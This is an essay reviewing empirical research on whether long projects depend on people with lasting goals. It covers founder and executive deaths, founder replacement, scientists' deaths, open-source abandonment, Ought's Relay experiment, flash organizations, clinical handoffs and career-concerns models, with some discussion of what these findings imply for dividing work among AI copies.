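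*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), a later version with much more data, covers nearly 1,500 deaths. It reports that sales fell by about 60 percent in larger startups, where the deaths mainly hurt growth, not survival. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the data came from 73,000 firms, and startups more than eight years old also had a lasting fall in sales. The later version counts anyone who owned at least 10 percent of the firm at the start as an entrepreneur, but in the earlier version, the deaths of 346 minority owners made little or no difference. Either the larger sample picked up effects of minority owners' deaths that the smaller one missed, or the deaths of main owners account for most of the average effect.

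A sudden change of leader might damage a firm whoever the leader is. To check this, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of 142 chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of 114 who had not. Both kinds of death reduced firms' chances of survival, but founders' deaths reduced them more. The difference narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level. Founders' deaths mattered mainly when the founder had been working for the firm, so the loss of an investor can't explain much of the effect.

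Founders may also matter to invention. Among US listed companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002, replacing a founder with a professional manager was associated with a 43.8 percent drop in patents, weighted by citations. Research spending did not explain the drop. Founder-led companies also produced more of both the most and the least successful inventions, as one would expect from people who take large risks on their own ideas.

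A 1985 study of 53 US companies, cited by Becker and Hvide, found that share prices tended to rise when a founding chief executive died. Later researchers pointed out that such a death can make a takeover easier, so prices might have risen because investors expected a bid, not because they were glad the founder was gone. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, 2024) reports that many chief executives' deaths cause large price changes, and that prices tend to rise when old chief executives die. The price changes also predicted how the companies would perform, so shareholders seem to know fairly well which leaders they can do without.

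### Employees, lenders and staff

Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues used records of US startups to study the deaths of "early joiners", employees who were not founders but were there in the first year. When an early joiner died, the surviving firms stayed smaller for at least ten years, and the reduction was about as large as after a founder's death. The death of someone who joined later caused only a small and temporary decline. If startups suffer because they lose the person who wants them to succeed, the death of an early joiner should do much less harm than the death of a founder.

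This suggests that much of the damage comes from losing what people acquire by being there at the beginning, such as knowledge of how everything works. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*, which describes the same research and counts 25,000 startups that suffered such a death, lists expertise, customer relationships and vision as examples. Norwegian employees who owned a minority share did not seem to matter as much, but few of them died, so the statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a real effect.

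Founders differed from early joiners in one respect, in that their deaths closed more firms. Perhaps the founder was the one who would have refused to give up. But founders usually own the firm, and their heirs may not want it. Heirs' choices can't be the whole explanation in Norway, where the bankruptcy rate doubled, because creditors, not heirs, force a firm into bankruptcy.

Other researchers have studied specific effects of losing a founder. Medeiros (2021) used confidential records from Brazil's central bank and found that a founder's death raised the probability that a startup would default on its debts by 7 percentage points, mainly when the founder had also been a manager. The firm may have lost the lender's trust, the manager's skill or both. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that more employees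 leave after a founder does, especially those who had worked with the founder longest. The effect was stronger in older and larger startups. A company can therefore stop needing a founder's daily work while its staff remain personally attached to the founder.

### Founders whom investors replaced

When a founder dies, nobody has chosen the time or agreed on a successor. Investors who replace a founder can choose both, and the results look quite different.

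In a simple comparison, startups that replace their founders do worse than those that don't. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which summarizes work by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, measures success by "liquidity events", in which investors can turn their shares into cash, as when another company buys the startup. According to the summary, the worse results could come from selection, because investors may replace founders when a startup is already in trouble.

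Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, therefore looked for something that affected how easily a founder could be replaced but not how well the startup was doing. They used state laws on non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a rival. Where courts enforce these agreements strictly, fewer experienced executives are free to take over a startup. Fourteen states changed their laws between 1995 and 2016, which altered the supply of replacements for reasons unrelated to any particular startup. When the researchers used only the differences in replacement caused by these changes, the result reversed, and replacing the founder improved performance.

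The method is valid only if the laws affect startups solely through the supply of new executives. That is debatable, because the laws also affect whether a startup can hire engineers from its rivals. The result applies only to startups with venture capital, and to founders whom investors would replace if they could find someone better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) describes a second study with a similar result. Prominent investors replaced chief executives more often, usually with outsiders who had already run a startup, and the replacements led to large improvements.

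Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish startups. Firms that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but the ones that survived grew considerably faster. Chen argued that the worst and best performers are the most likely to change leaders, because the founder's ability doesn't match the business.

These results are evidence against the claim that the same person must want the outcome from beginning to end, but they do not show that nobody needs to want it. When a founder leaves a venture-backed startup, the investors still own much of the company, and they choose a successor who will pursue what they want. By contrast, a death at a small Norwegian firm may remove the only person who was trying to make it grow.

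Becker and Hvide mention another study that supports this reading. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg studied 156 fast-growing companies from their first venture funding until they sold shares to the public. The companies changed managers quite often, but almost none changed their line of business. At least in these cases, a company's purpose could be steadier than its management. However, all of the companies were successes, so we don't know how many failed companies also kept to their line of business, and a line of business is a much looser goal than a finished tunnel.

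### Scientists and inventors

When a scientist dies, their colleagues keep their own laboratories and aims, so they can show what happens when people lose a collaborator but still have their goals. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) began with 10,349 leading life scientists, identified by their grants, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 248 had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. The researchers excluded 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming, which left 112. Those scientists had an average of 47 co-authors each, which gave 5,267 pairs of scientist and co-author to follow.

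One study compared co-authors of eminent scientists who had died with co-authors of eminent scientists who had not. The two groups had similar career lengths and had published at similar rates before the deaths. After a scientist's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

An eminent scientist can help colleagues by giving them ideas or by getting them grants and favorable treatment from journals. The decline was steeper for co-authors who worked on closely related topics and for co-authors of heavily cited scientists. Former trainees did not suffer most, and neither did co-authors of scientists with close ties to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, who should have suffered most if grants had been the important part. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost an irreplaceable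 source of ideas.

A decline of 5 to 8 percent is much smaller than the halving of sales in Norway, though sales and papers are hard to compare. The co-authors held faculty posts, and many had other collaborators. The researchers did not follow graduate students, whose projects depend much more on the principal investigator, and they did not record whether anyone finished the dead scientist's own experiments.

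Inventors can depend closely on each other. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records for US inventors from 1996 to 2012. Eight years after a co-inventor died prematurely, the surviving inventor earned about 4 percent less than a comparable inventor and produced about 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, whose members had learned over the years to work well together. A replacement with the same skills and goal would not have that shared experience, and written records would not supply it.

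### What outsiders do after a star dies

The deaths hurt the scientists' co-authors but did not necessarily hurt science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died. They defined each field by taking papers from the scientist's last five years and using a program to find articles on similar subjects. They compared these fields with similar ones whose leading scientists had not died. Not all the deaths were sudden, since 229 of the scientists died after long illnesses.

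Collaborators published fewer papers in the field after the scientist's death, as one would expect from the earlier study. But people who had never worked with the scientist published markedly more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Many of them came from other fields and drew on a different literature, and existing competitors did not take over the field.

The researchers found little sign that the dead scientists had used grants or journals to keep newcomers out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Fewer newcomers arrived after the death when the scientist's main collaborators still controlled funding or publication, or formed a close group.

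Suppose the scientist had spent twenty years trying to prove that a certain protein causes a disease. After the scientist dies, collaborators work less on that question, and newcomers bring their own. Someone who cared about the protein would say the work had drifted, while someone who cared about curing the disease might be pleased. A research field has no single end result, so we can't tell from Azoulay and his colleagues' findings whether a project with one would have survived the death. The findings do show that a powerful person's lasting commitment can hold back better work by others.

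### Open-source projects

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software, and volunteers write much of it. When the main developers of a project stop, nobody has a duty to replace them. Programmers call the number of people whose loss would stall a project its "truck factor", from the idea of developers being hit by a truck.

*On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. In 16 percent of them, all the developers in the truck factor, the smallest group whose departure would stall the project, had stopped contributing at some point. Of these projects, 41 percent recovered when new core developers took over. The new developers often stepped in because they used the software themselves.

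This fits the history of the ARPANET, where Taylor had his own reason to want a network. Users of a program already want it to work, so developers don't need to pass that goal on to their successors. To take over, users mainly need the knowledge and the right to change the code.

These developers did not die, and their departures weren't random. People often stop working on software because a better program has appeared, and such a project might have faded even if they had stayed. Avelino and colleagues also counted a project as surviving only if new core developers took over, so they would have missed any project that carried on well through small contributions from people who weren't responsible for it. Their figures suggest that successors are hard to find, but don't show whether a project could do without one.

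### When persistence does harm

People who hold a goal for a long time also become attached to the decisions they made along the way. A bank manager who approved a loan may keep believing that the borrower will recover, partly because giving up would mean admitting a mistake. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. The new managers had not approved the loans, so they could more easily see that the loans would not be repaid.

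But a new manager also has a reason to write off too much, because losses in the first year look like the predecessor's fault and make the following years look better. Rickover similarly complained that rotating officers could blame whoever came before them. Banks with growing bad loans may also be more likely to replace their managers. The evidence supports the idea that a departure can help a bank recognize a failure, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from clearer judgment.

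Drug development is an example in which firms must choose whether to continue a project. A new drug usually goes through a small Phase I trial for safety, a Phase II trial for signs that it works, and a large Phase III trial before regulators decide on it. Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002 in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004). Small firms that had not yet developed a successful drug were more likely than established firms to move a candidate from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III or won approval.

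Small firms stopped fewer of their drugs after Phase I than established companies did, but they should have stopped more if their drugs were simply worse. Guedj and Scharfstein think managers with only one viable candidate were reluctant to abandon it because the firm might have nothing else to do. An established company with several drugs in development could drop a weak one and reassign the staff. The pattern was stronger in small firms with plenty of cash, which could afford to continue.

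These managers seem to have wanted their firm to survive. As long as the drug looks promising, someone who wants the firm to survive and someone who wants a cure for cancer will make the same decision. They will decide differently when the early results are poor, because the person who wants a cure would rather spend the money on a better drug. A lasting goal helps a long project only if the goal is the end result, and people who have worked on a plan for years may come to care about the plan itself instead.

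### What a death takes away

When the head of a small company dies, the company loses knowledge that nobody had written down, personal relationships with customers and lenders, and someone with the authority to settle disputes. It may also lose the person with the drive to keep it working toward its goal when others would have stopped. Only this last loss bears directly on whether long-term work needs people with lasting goals, and most of the studies can't separate its effects from those of the other losses.

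Different events take away different things, so comparing them helps.

| Event | Knowledge and contacts | Authority | Drive toward the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder dies | Mostly lost | Passes to heirs or a successor | Lost, unless someone else shares it |
| Investors replace a founder, who stays with the company | Mostly kept | Passes to the successor | Investors and successor may supply it |
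| An early employee dies | Partly lost | Unchanged | The founder's remains |
| A chief executive's child dies | Kept | Unchanged | Attention falls for a time |

The case in the second row occurs in practice. *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"* distinguishes founders who stay with the company after losing the top job from those who leave. If companies did equally well in both cases, the founder's knowledge would seem to matter little once a successor was in place. But founders who stay probably get on better with their investors, so the comparison would need something like the legal changes that Ewens and Marx used.

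The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of drive. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010) covers 6,753 deaths of Danish chief executives and members of their families between 1994 and 2002. When a spouse or child dies, the chief executive keeps their knowledge, contacts and formal authority but has less time and energy for the company. Profit from operations, as a percentage of the company's assets, fell by 1.7 percentage points after the death of a chief executive and by 0.7 points after the death of a relative.

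Further results make it likely that the chief executive's attention was responsible for the effect on profits. The death of a child had the largest effect and the death of a spouse the next largest, while the death of a mother-in-law had no significant effect. The deaths of relatives under 16 or over 75, who would rarely have worked for the company, had about as much effect as the deaths of other relatives. The deaths of individual board members and their relatives had no reliable effect on profits. Becker and Hvide ran a similar test in Norway and found that the death of a spouse or child significantly reduced a firm's chance of survival only when the chief executive was also its founder.

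Grief affects concentration and working hours, and a chief executive who has lost a child may want the company to succeed in ten years just as much as before. The ratio of 0.7 to 1.7, about two fifths, therefore doesn't measure how much of a chief executive's contribution comes from drive. The Danish profits recovered from the third year on, which fits a temporary loss of attention. Bennedsen and colleagues provide good evidence that companies need their leaders to pay attention, but much weaker evidence that they need them to have long-term goals.

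In the studies of early employees and co-authors, someone else still has the goal after the loss. Both found lasting damage, so losing knowledge and working relationships can do great harm even when the person in charge remains. Some of the harm that follows a founder's death must therefore come from those losses too. The difference in harm between losing a founder and losing an early employee would not measure the founder's drive, because founders usually know more than early employees do.

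Another problem is that sales, profits, patents and papers measure how well people and companies are doing, not whether a particular long project reached its original goal. A company can lose half its sales and still finish a tunnel it had started, or grow quickly after abandoning it. The open-source study followed individual projects, but it recorded whether developers were active, not whether the software came to do what its developers had planned.

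A better design would use several hundred multi-year projects whose managers rotate on fixed dates, as in the armed forces. Each outgoing manager would pass on records and contacts and stay on as an adviser for six months, and each new manager would have the same authority. The researchers would choose half of the new managers by lot and make them answer for the project's final result, even after they had moved to another post. The rest would answer only for the work completed during their own terms. Years later, the researchers would count how many projects in each group reached their original goal, looking especially at projects whose plans had failed along the way.

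If the two groups did equally well, that would suggest that a manager's commitment to the end result adds little once a successor has the necessary knowledge and authority. Even then, a committed official higher up might have been correcting the managers, so the researchers would need to record who ordered each major change of plan. They would also need to ask managers what they were trying to achieve, since a manager can have long-term goals despite a short term in office.

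## Work done by people who see only one piece

A new project manager can find out what the project is for, but many people who work on large projects know much less. A firm that makes bolts for the lining of a railway tunnel needs only a drawing and a delivery date, and the bolts will be just as good if nobody there has heard of the railway. If people could divide every part of a long project into pieces like this, workers who never looked beyond their own piece could do almost all of it, and only whoever divided the work would have to think about the end result.

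### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tried an extreme version of this with computer programmers. It was studying *factored cognition*, the idea that people can solve hard intellectual problems by breaking them into pieces that someone can solve without knowing about the whole problem. The idea came from AI safety research. Recording ten minutes of a person's work is much easier than recording ten years of it, so developers might train an AI to imitate short stretches of human work and then have many copies work together. Such a system would be useful only if large problems can be broken into small enough pieces.

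Ought's *Progress update* (2018) called the experiment Relay and described it as a short exploratory project, meant to show how people would divide up problems if the software did not impose a structure on them. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report what happened. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing computer programs. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of two or more positive whole numbers. (For 5, there are six ways, including 4 + 1 and 2 + 2 + 1.)

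The first player read the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this work, then took over the document and editor for ten minutes. This continued until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of about seven ten-minute turns per problem. Goldhaber and Evans thought one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Fifteen of the problems had five players or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes of work each, including the time each player spent catching up.

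The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but in the code that tracked which digits a number contained, one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, because ten minutes each was not enough time to understand the problem and the code well enough to find it. On another problem, the players' answer was wrong by about one part in a hundred million.

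One player later described opening a ten-page document and needing the whole turn to read it. This player made the most progress when somebody earlier in the chain had left a clear next step. For example, a problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Players used brackets and crossed-out text to show later players which notes to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of working on the problem.

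Goldhaber and Evans did not run a careful comparison with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later said he had learned little about factored cognition in general from the experiment, because the problems, the teams or the software might have caused the failures.

Relay is still useful for the question about lasting goals because the goal stayed the same through every handoff. Each player could read the original problem, and the website's answer never changed. The chains failed anyway, because the players could not pass on their understanding of the work. But nobody was responsible for a whole chain, either. One person who spent seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers might well have found the faulty line, but Relay can't show whether that would have been due to a better understanding of the code or a determination to finish.

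### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that anyone who had worked at a company should have expected Relay to fail, though he warned readers that he was deliberately giving a one-sided version of his views. His main evidence came from ordinary business. He expects that a business owner who is also an expert on contracts would usually produce a much better contract than an owner who knows only what she wants, working with a lawyer who knows only the law. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could code and with people who understood their own mortgages. Companies would gain a great deal from a general solution to this problem, but he thinks they have not found one.

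He accepted that some work, such as assembly-line work, divides well, but he objected to relying on division for everything. If a research program has a hundred essential parts and people can divide ninety-nine of them, the one they can't divide can still stop the program.

Wentworth also repeated a Relay player's account that people mostly redid each other's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans's report only partly supports this. Many players struggled with the notes, but on a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on earlier work and reached the right answer.

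An engineer in the discussion gave a more specific reason why some work is hard to divide. On the many teams of about ten people he had been on, members constantly had to explain things to each other, until everyone understood much of everyone else's part. The best solution to a laser problem might be to change the software, and the best solution to a chip problem might be to find out that the customer needed something slightly different. He thought the project would collapse if a hundred people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. In the tunnel, the ventilation engineer might find that no fan fits above the trains. If she sees only her own specification, she will keep looking for a smaller fan, even though buying slightly lower trains might be cheapest.

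Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he had predicted Relay's difficulties before anyone played it. He had guessed that one hard puzzle would need more than 1,500 turns. But he had thought a 45-minute puzzle much more feasible, and he would have been more optimistic about turns of thirty minutes. He also thought that companies were a poor guide to what copies of an AI could do together, for several reasons:

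- An AI trained only to do its assigned task might not have the private ambitions that cause office politics.
- Developers could work out an elaborate method of cooperation once and give it to every copy, while a company has to teach its methods to each employee.
- There could be vastly more copies than any company has staff.

Wentworth agreed that working out a method once could be an advantage, but said it should then be central to the proposals and researchers should test it on people. He was not persuaded by the argument from numbers, because organizations seem to work worse as they grow. He also thought Shah blamed office politics for too much, since most people in bureaucracies are honestly trying to help.

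Wei Dai, who also took part, defended the point about politics, arguing that economists usually explain waste inside and between companies by assuming that people want different things, and that much of the waste in their theories disappears without that assumption. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly did want the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating what each person could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, but had to pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. They trusted each other to be honest, but the price still saved a lot of time because it's hard to know how much an outing is worth to someone else.

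Giving everyone the same lasting goal should fix most coordination failures if they happen mainly because people want different things, but it will not be enough if they happen mainly because each person knows something the others don't. Relay and the shared house are small pieces of evidence that scattered knowledge causes trouble by itself, but they don't show how much of the trouble in a large company comes from each source.

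Ought later tested whether people who see only one piece can judge it. Researchers wrote arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews, then showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. The participants' judgments exposed some of the false arguments, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments had at most five steps. Someone who approves an AI's work one step at a time, as in Carlsmith's example, would be in much the same position if she couldn't follow the whole plan.

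### Fixed plans and changeable ones

Companies also divide work by *crowdsourcing*, using a website to give tasks to a large number of people, often for a small payment. This works well for labeling pictures of galaxies or transcribing speech, because each task hardly depends on the others. In *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Towne and colleagues tried to divide programming in a similar way, hoping more people could contribute and work in parallel. Even on simple tasks, workers are not fully separate. They talk by phone, on forums and in person, and sometimes help each other with the tasks, although the software is designed as if each person worked alone.

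Researchers at Stanford tried to use crowdsourcing for harder projects by hiring experts. In Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues' *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, the experts worked through a planned sequence of tasks and handed each result to the next person. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, later examined six teams, with 22 workers in all, that followed a planned workflow to build websites. The workflow helped people coordinate, but in many cases it stopped them from changing course when they needed to.

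The same researchers had run into this problem themselves. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, in *Flash Organizations* (2017), say that they first tried planned teams on open-ended goals and that the teams "kept failing" because nobody could break the goals down completely in advance. Their new version, the flash organization, also used freelancers who had never met, but it worked differently:

1. A leader with a goal set up roles, such as designer or Android programmer, and arranged them in a hierarchy.
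2. Software called Foundry emailed freelancers who had passed a test for the role. The first to accept started work, usually within about fourteen minutes.
3. When a worker finished a task, the person one level up accepted it or sent it back.
4. Any worker could copy the current plan, change its tasks, roles or deadlines, and send the new version one level up for approval. Programmers propose changes to shared code in much the same way, and Apollo's engineers did something similar for hardware.

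The researchers recruited three leaders from outside their group and gave each one a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted an app for ambulance crews to send details of injured patients ahead to the hospital. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning workshops with clients. Together the three leaders used 93 freelancers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. The median task took about three hours. All three leaders were satisfied with the results, which outside experts rated acceptable.

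The plans changed constantly. When the medical student showed an early version of the app to local users, he learned that it did not work for the most serious injuries. He sketched a new design, and his team leads turned it into fifteen new tasks. The game makers hired twelve poets to write a short verse for each card, then realized that they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to rework the verses. The verses were easy to write separately, but making their tone consistent required someone to look at all of them together.

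Team leads made 68 percent of the 566 changes to the plans across the three projects. The figures for the individual projects imply that the three leaders made 22 percent and ordinary workers 9 percent, though the summary in *Flash Organizations* gives these two numbers the other way around. The medical student made only 7 percent of the changes to his own project, where the lead Android programmer became the leader in practice.

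Flash organizations therefore had a way to change the plan during the work, people with the authority to approve changes, and a leader who knew what the product was for and stayed until it was finished. In fixed workflows, people could finish their own tasks but had no way to redirect the project. The three leaders pursued the overall goal throughout, while nearly everyone else had a limited role, much as on the Manhattan Project.

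Every flash organization had both leaders and changeable plans, so the study can't separate their effects. It also had no comparison group working toward the same three goals. The researchers said they only wanted to show that such organizations could succeed, and that work requiring years of experience, such as maintaining Google's code base, might suit them badly. Leaders also tended to rehire the same people, so even in six weeks the organizations began to acquire regular staff. No leader left, so the projects don't show whether a new leader could have taken over.

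### What drug companies contract out

Since the mid-1980s, drug companies have hired contract research organizations to run some of their clinical trials. In *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries*, Azoulay (2004) found that companies were more likely to contract out the coordination of trials that mostly produced data, and to assign to their own teams the trials that mostly produced knowledge. The study covered 53 firms, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Acquiring Knowledge Within and Across Firm Boundaries*, and the pattern remained after he controlled for several other explanations.

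Suppose a company hires a contractor for a trial of a blood-pressure drug with 5,000 patients at a hundred hospitals. Everyone knows what to measure, so the company mainly needs complete and accurate records. It can count the records, check a sample against hospital files, and pay the contractor accordingly. But in a forty-patient trial of a drug whose effects nobody understands well, a strange reaction in three patients might be the most valuable result, because it could suggest another use for the drug. A contractor paid for each completed record has little reason to investigate that reaction.

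Azoulay's explanation is similar. A contractor is good at giving its staff strong incentives to do a narrow set of tasks that someone can monitor. Inside a drug company, pay depends less on any one measure and managers use judgment to evaluate employees, so employees have more reason to divide their effort sensibly between collecting data and noticing what the data mean. The earlier version describes interviews at six drug and biotechnology firms, in which Azoulay found that companies also relied on informal understandings with their employees. Economists call these *relational contracts*, and they work because both sides expect to deal with each other again. An employee may investigate the strange reaction because she expects her manager to remember it at the next promotion.

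These results suggest that a task's length doesn't determine whether it suits a contractor. A trial with 5,000 patients may take years and still be easy to contract out, because the company can check the work as it arrives. Even then, the company has usually chosen the drug and the question, and it decides what to do with the answer. The results show only what managers chose, and managers can be wrong, so they don't show which arrangement produces better drugs.

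### What gets lost in a handoff

Relay's players divided their work by time, unlike Azoulay's contractors. Each player had the whole problem for ten minutes, then passed it on. Hospitals also divide work by time every day, when a resident (a doctor in training) finishes a shift and hands over patients to another resident who may never have met them.

In 2014 the pediatrician Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a program to improve these handoffs at nine children's residency programs in the United States and Canada. Residents learned to cover the same points each time, whose initials spell I-PASS:

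- illness severity, or how sick the patient is
- a patient summary
- an action list of what remains to be done
- situation awareness and contingency plans, or what might go wrong and what to do about it
- synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back

The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the hospitals introduced the program. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harmful events fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after, so the improvement did not come from talking longer.

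Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. The study compared results over time and did not randomly assign residents to the program, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. However, the rate of harmful events that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the drop in errors was not simply due to healthier patients or researchers counting fewer events. The residents presumably cared as much about their patients' recovery before the program as after it. As in Relay, people who shared a goal did better or worse depending on what they told each other.

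Knowledge can fade over a series of handoffs, just as the tunnel directors' purpose could. If each handoff keeps 95 percent of what matters about a project, about 36 percent (0.95^20) remains after twenty. The 95 percent is invented, and people on real projects also learn new things and rediscover old ones. But a project that changes staff every year could easily have twenty handoffs in a single post.

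Written records reduce the loss if newcomers can read the original. Suppose the team writes down 80 percent of what matters at the start, and everyone who joins reads that document. Only the other 20 percent passes from person to person, so after twenty handoffs 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95^20, or about 87 percent, remains. If people can write down only 30 percent, because the rest is skill and judgment, about 55 percent remains. If each person reads only the previous person's summary and then writes a new one, the losses multiply again, even though everything is in writing.

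Records also take time to read. If a Relay player needs eight minutes to catch up, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for work and a thirty-minute turn leaves twenty-two. Tripling the turn gives eleven times as much working time, which supports Shah's guess that longer turns would have gone better. An engineer with an eighteen-month contract who spends her first month reading still has 94 percent of her time left. People who stay for a year or two may therefore manage with records that are too long for someone who stays for ten minutes. The same arithmetic applies when one AI agent passes unfinished work to another.

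Records preserve mistakes as well as knowledge. The faulty line in Pandigital Step Numbers passed through 41 players unchanged. Newcomers sometimes notice what their predecessors missed, as the new managers of the California banks seem to have done with bad loans, but only if they have time to check and some reason to doubt what they have read. In the discussion of Relay, Goldhaber described an experiment in which people took turns improving a tool and could tell the next person only a limited amount. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suspected that people given a theory stopped experimenting too early.

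## Whether contractors and short-term staff have short-term goals

Relay's players worked on each puzzle for ten minutes, and most of the freelancers in the flash organizations spent a few hours on a task. But they all had lives outside this work that they expected to continue for decades. Since everyone cares about something beyond their shift, no organization has ever been staffed by workers who care only about the shift itself.

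The main objection to using human organizations as evidence about AI is that limited roles may work only because the people in them have careers, reputations and plans for later life. To test this, we need to know how workers' long-range goals affect the projects they work on.

### Working for next year's pay

Economists call the person who wants a job done the principal and the person who does it the agent, and they study what happens when the principal can't see everything the agent does. The principal can pay for results, but results also depend on luck, and agents dislike pay that depends on luck. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reviews this tradeoff and newer models, including models of career concerns, in which workers care about how their performance today will affect their pay later.

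Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, built a model of career concerns to examine the economist Eugene Fama's idea that managers would work hard without bonuses because they care about their reputations. Suppose the tunnel's ventilation engineer will work for two more years and then retire. Her output each year is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and neither they nor she knows exactly how able she is. At the start of each year they pay her what they expect her to produce.

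If employers are as unsure about a worker's ability as they are about luck, they will attribute half of any surprise in her output to each. Suppose she works harder in the first year and produces an extra $10,000. Employers raise their estimate of her ability by $5,000 and pay her $5,000 more in the second year. Extra effort is worth it to her as long as it costs her less than 50 cents for each dollar she produces. In the second year, no later pay depends on what she does, so she has no reason to make an effort.

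Employers understand a worker's incentives, so they expect her to work hard and allow for that when they estimate her ability. But she still has to work hard, because otherwise they would mistake her weaker results for a lack of ability.

Under the same assumptions, Holmstrom's formula implies that an extra dollar of output in the first year of a ten-year career brings the worker 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about $1.93, in later pay. The extra output raises every later estimate of her ability, though by less each year. An extra dollar in the fifth year brings 65 cents, in the ninth year 10 cents, and in the last year nothing. The return falls because employers come to know her ability better and because she has fewer years left to benefit. Since the output itself is worth only a dollar, she works too hard early in her career and too little late in it.

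Career concerns can make someone on a short contract do good work whose benefits arrive after she has left. But Holmstrom showed that what is good for a worker's reputation "need be only weakly related" to what is good for the firm. He compared such workers to students who work hard for grades even when the studying has no productive value.

The model leaves out supervision, habit and pride, and real people don't stop working in the year before they retire. More modestly, it predicts that something else has to replace career concerns as they fade. In *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, Gibbons and Murphy (1991) reasoned that pay should depend most strongly on results for workers close to retirement. They found support for this in the relation between chief executives' pay and their companies' share prices.

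### Chief executives in their last years

A chief executive who is about to leave will usually not benefit from research that pays off in ten years. Research also reduces this year's profits, because accountants count its cost immediately. If people invest in the distant future mainly to advance their own careers, research spending should fall as a chief executive's departure approaches.

Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that chief executives in industries that do a lot of research spent less on it in their final years. The cuts were smaller when the chief executive owned more of the company's stock. Dechow and Sloan found no sign that poor performance explained the cuts. The cuts also didn't coincide with lower spending on things like buildings, whose cost accountants spread over many years. Executives who wanted good profits in their last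 few years would behave this way.

Gibbons and Murphy also expected executives to cut investment before leaving, but their *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992) reported that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years. Cazier's *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs* (2011) found that the evidence for cuts came mostly from comparing different executives. Steel companies, for example, spend less on research than software companies. If they also tend to have older chief executives, research spending would appear to fall near retirement even if nobody had cut it. When Cazier followed the same chief executives of large and medium-sized US companies over time, he found no cuts.

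Boards may also prevent research cuts that executives would otherwise make. According to *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, a 2004 study by Cheng found that pay committees adjust executives' pay as they near retirement to discourage such cuts. If so, steady research spending doesn't show that departing executives still care about the distant future, since the board may be paying them to maintain it.

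The management magazine strategy+business describes a study of chief executives on fixed-term contracts, whose end dates are known years ahead. Investment fell 8 percent in the second-to-last year of the contract and another 9 percent in the last, a total of about 16 percent. This may not be only short-sightedness, since a departing executive may also hold back to let the next one choose the new projects.

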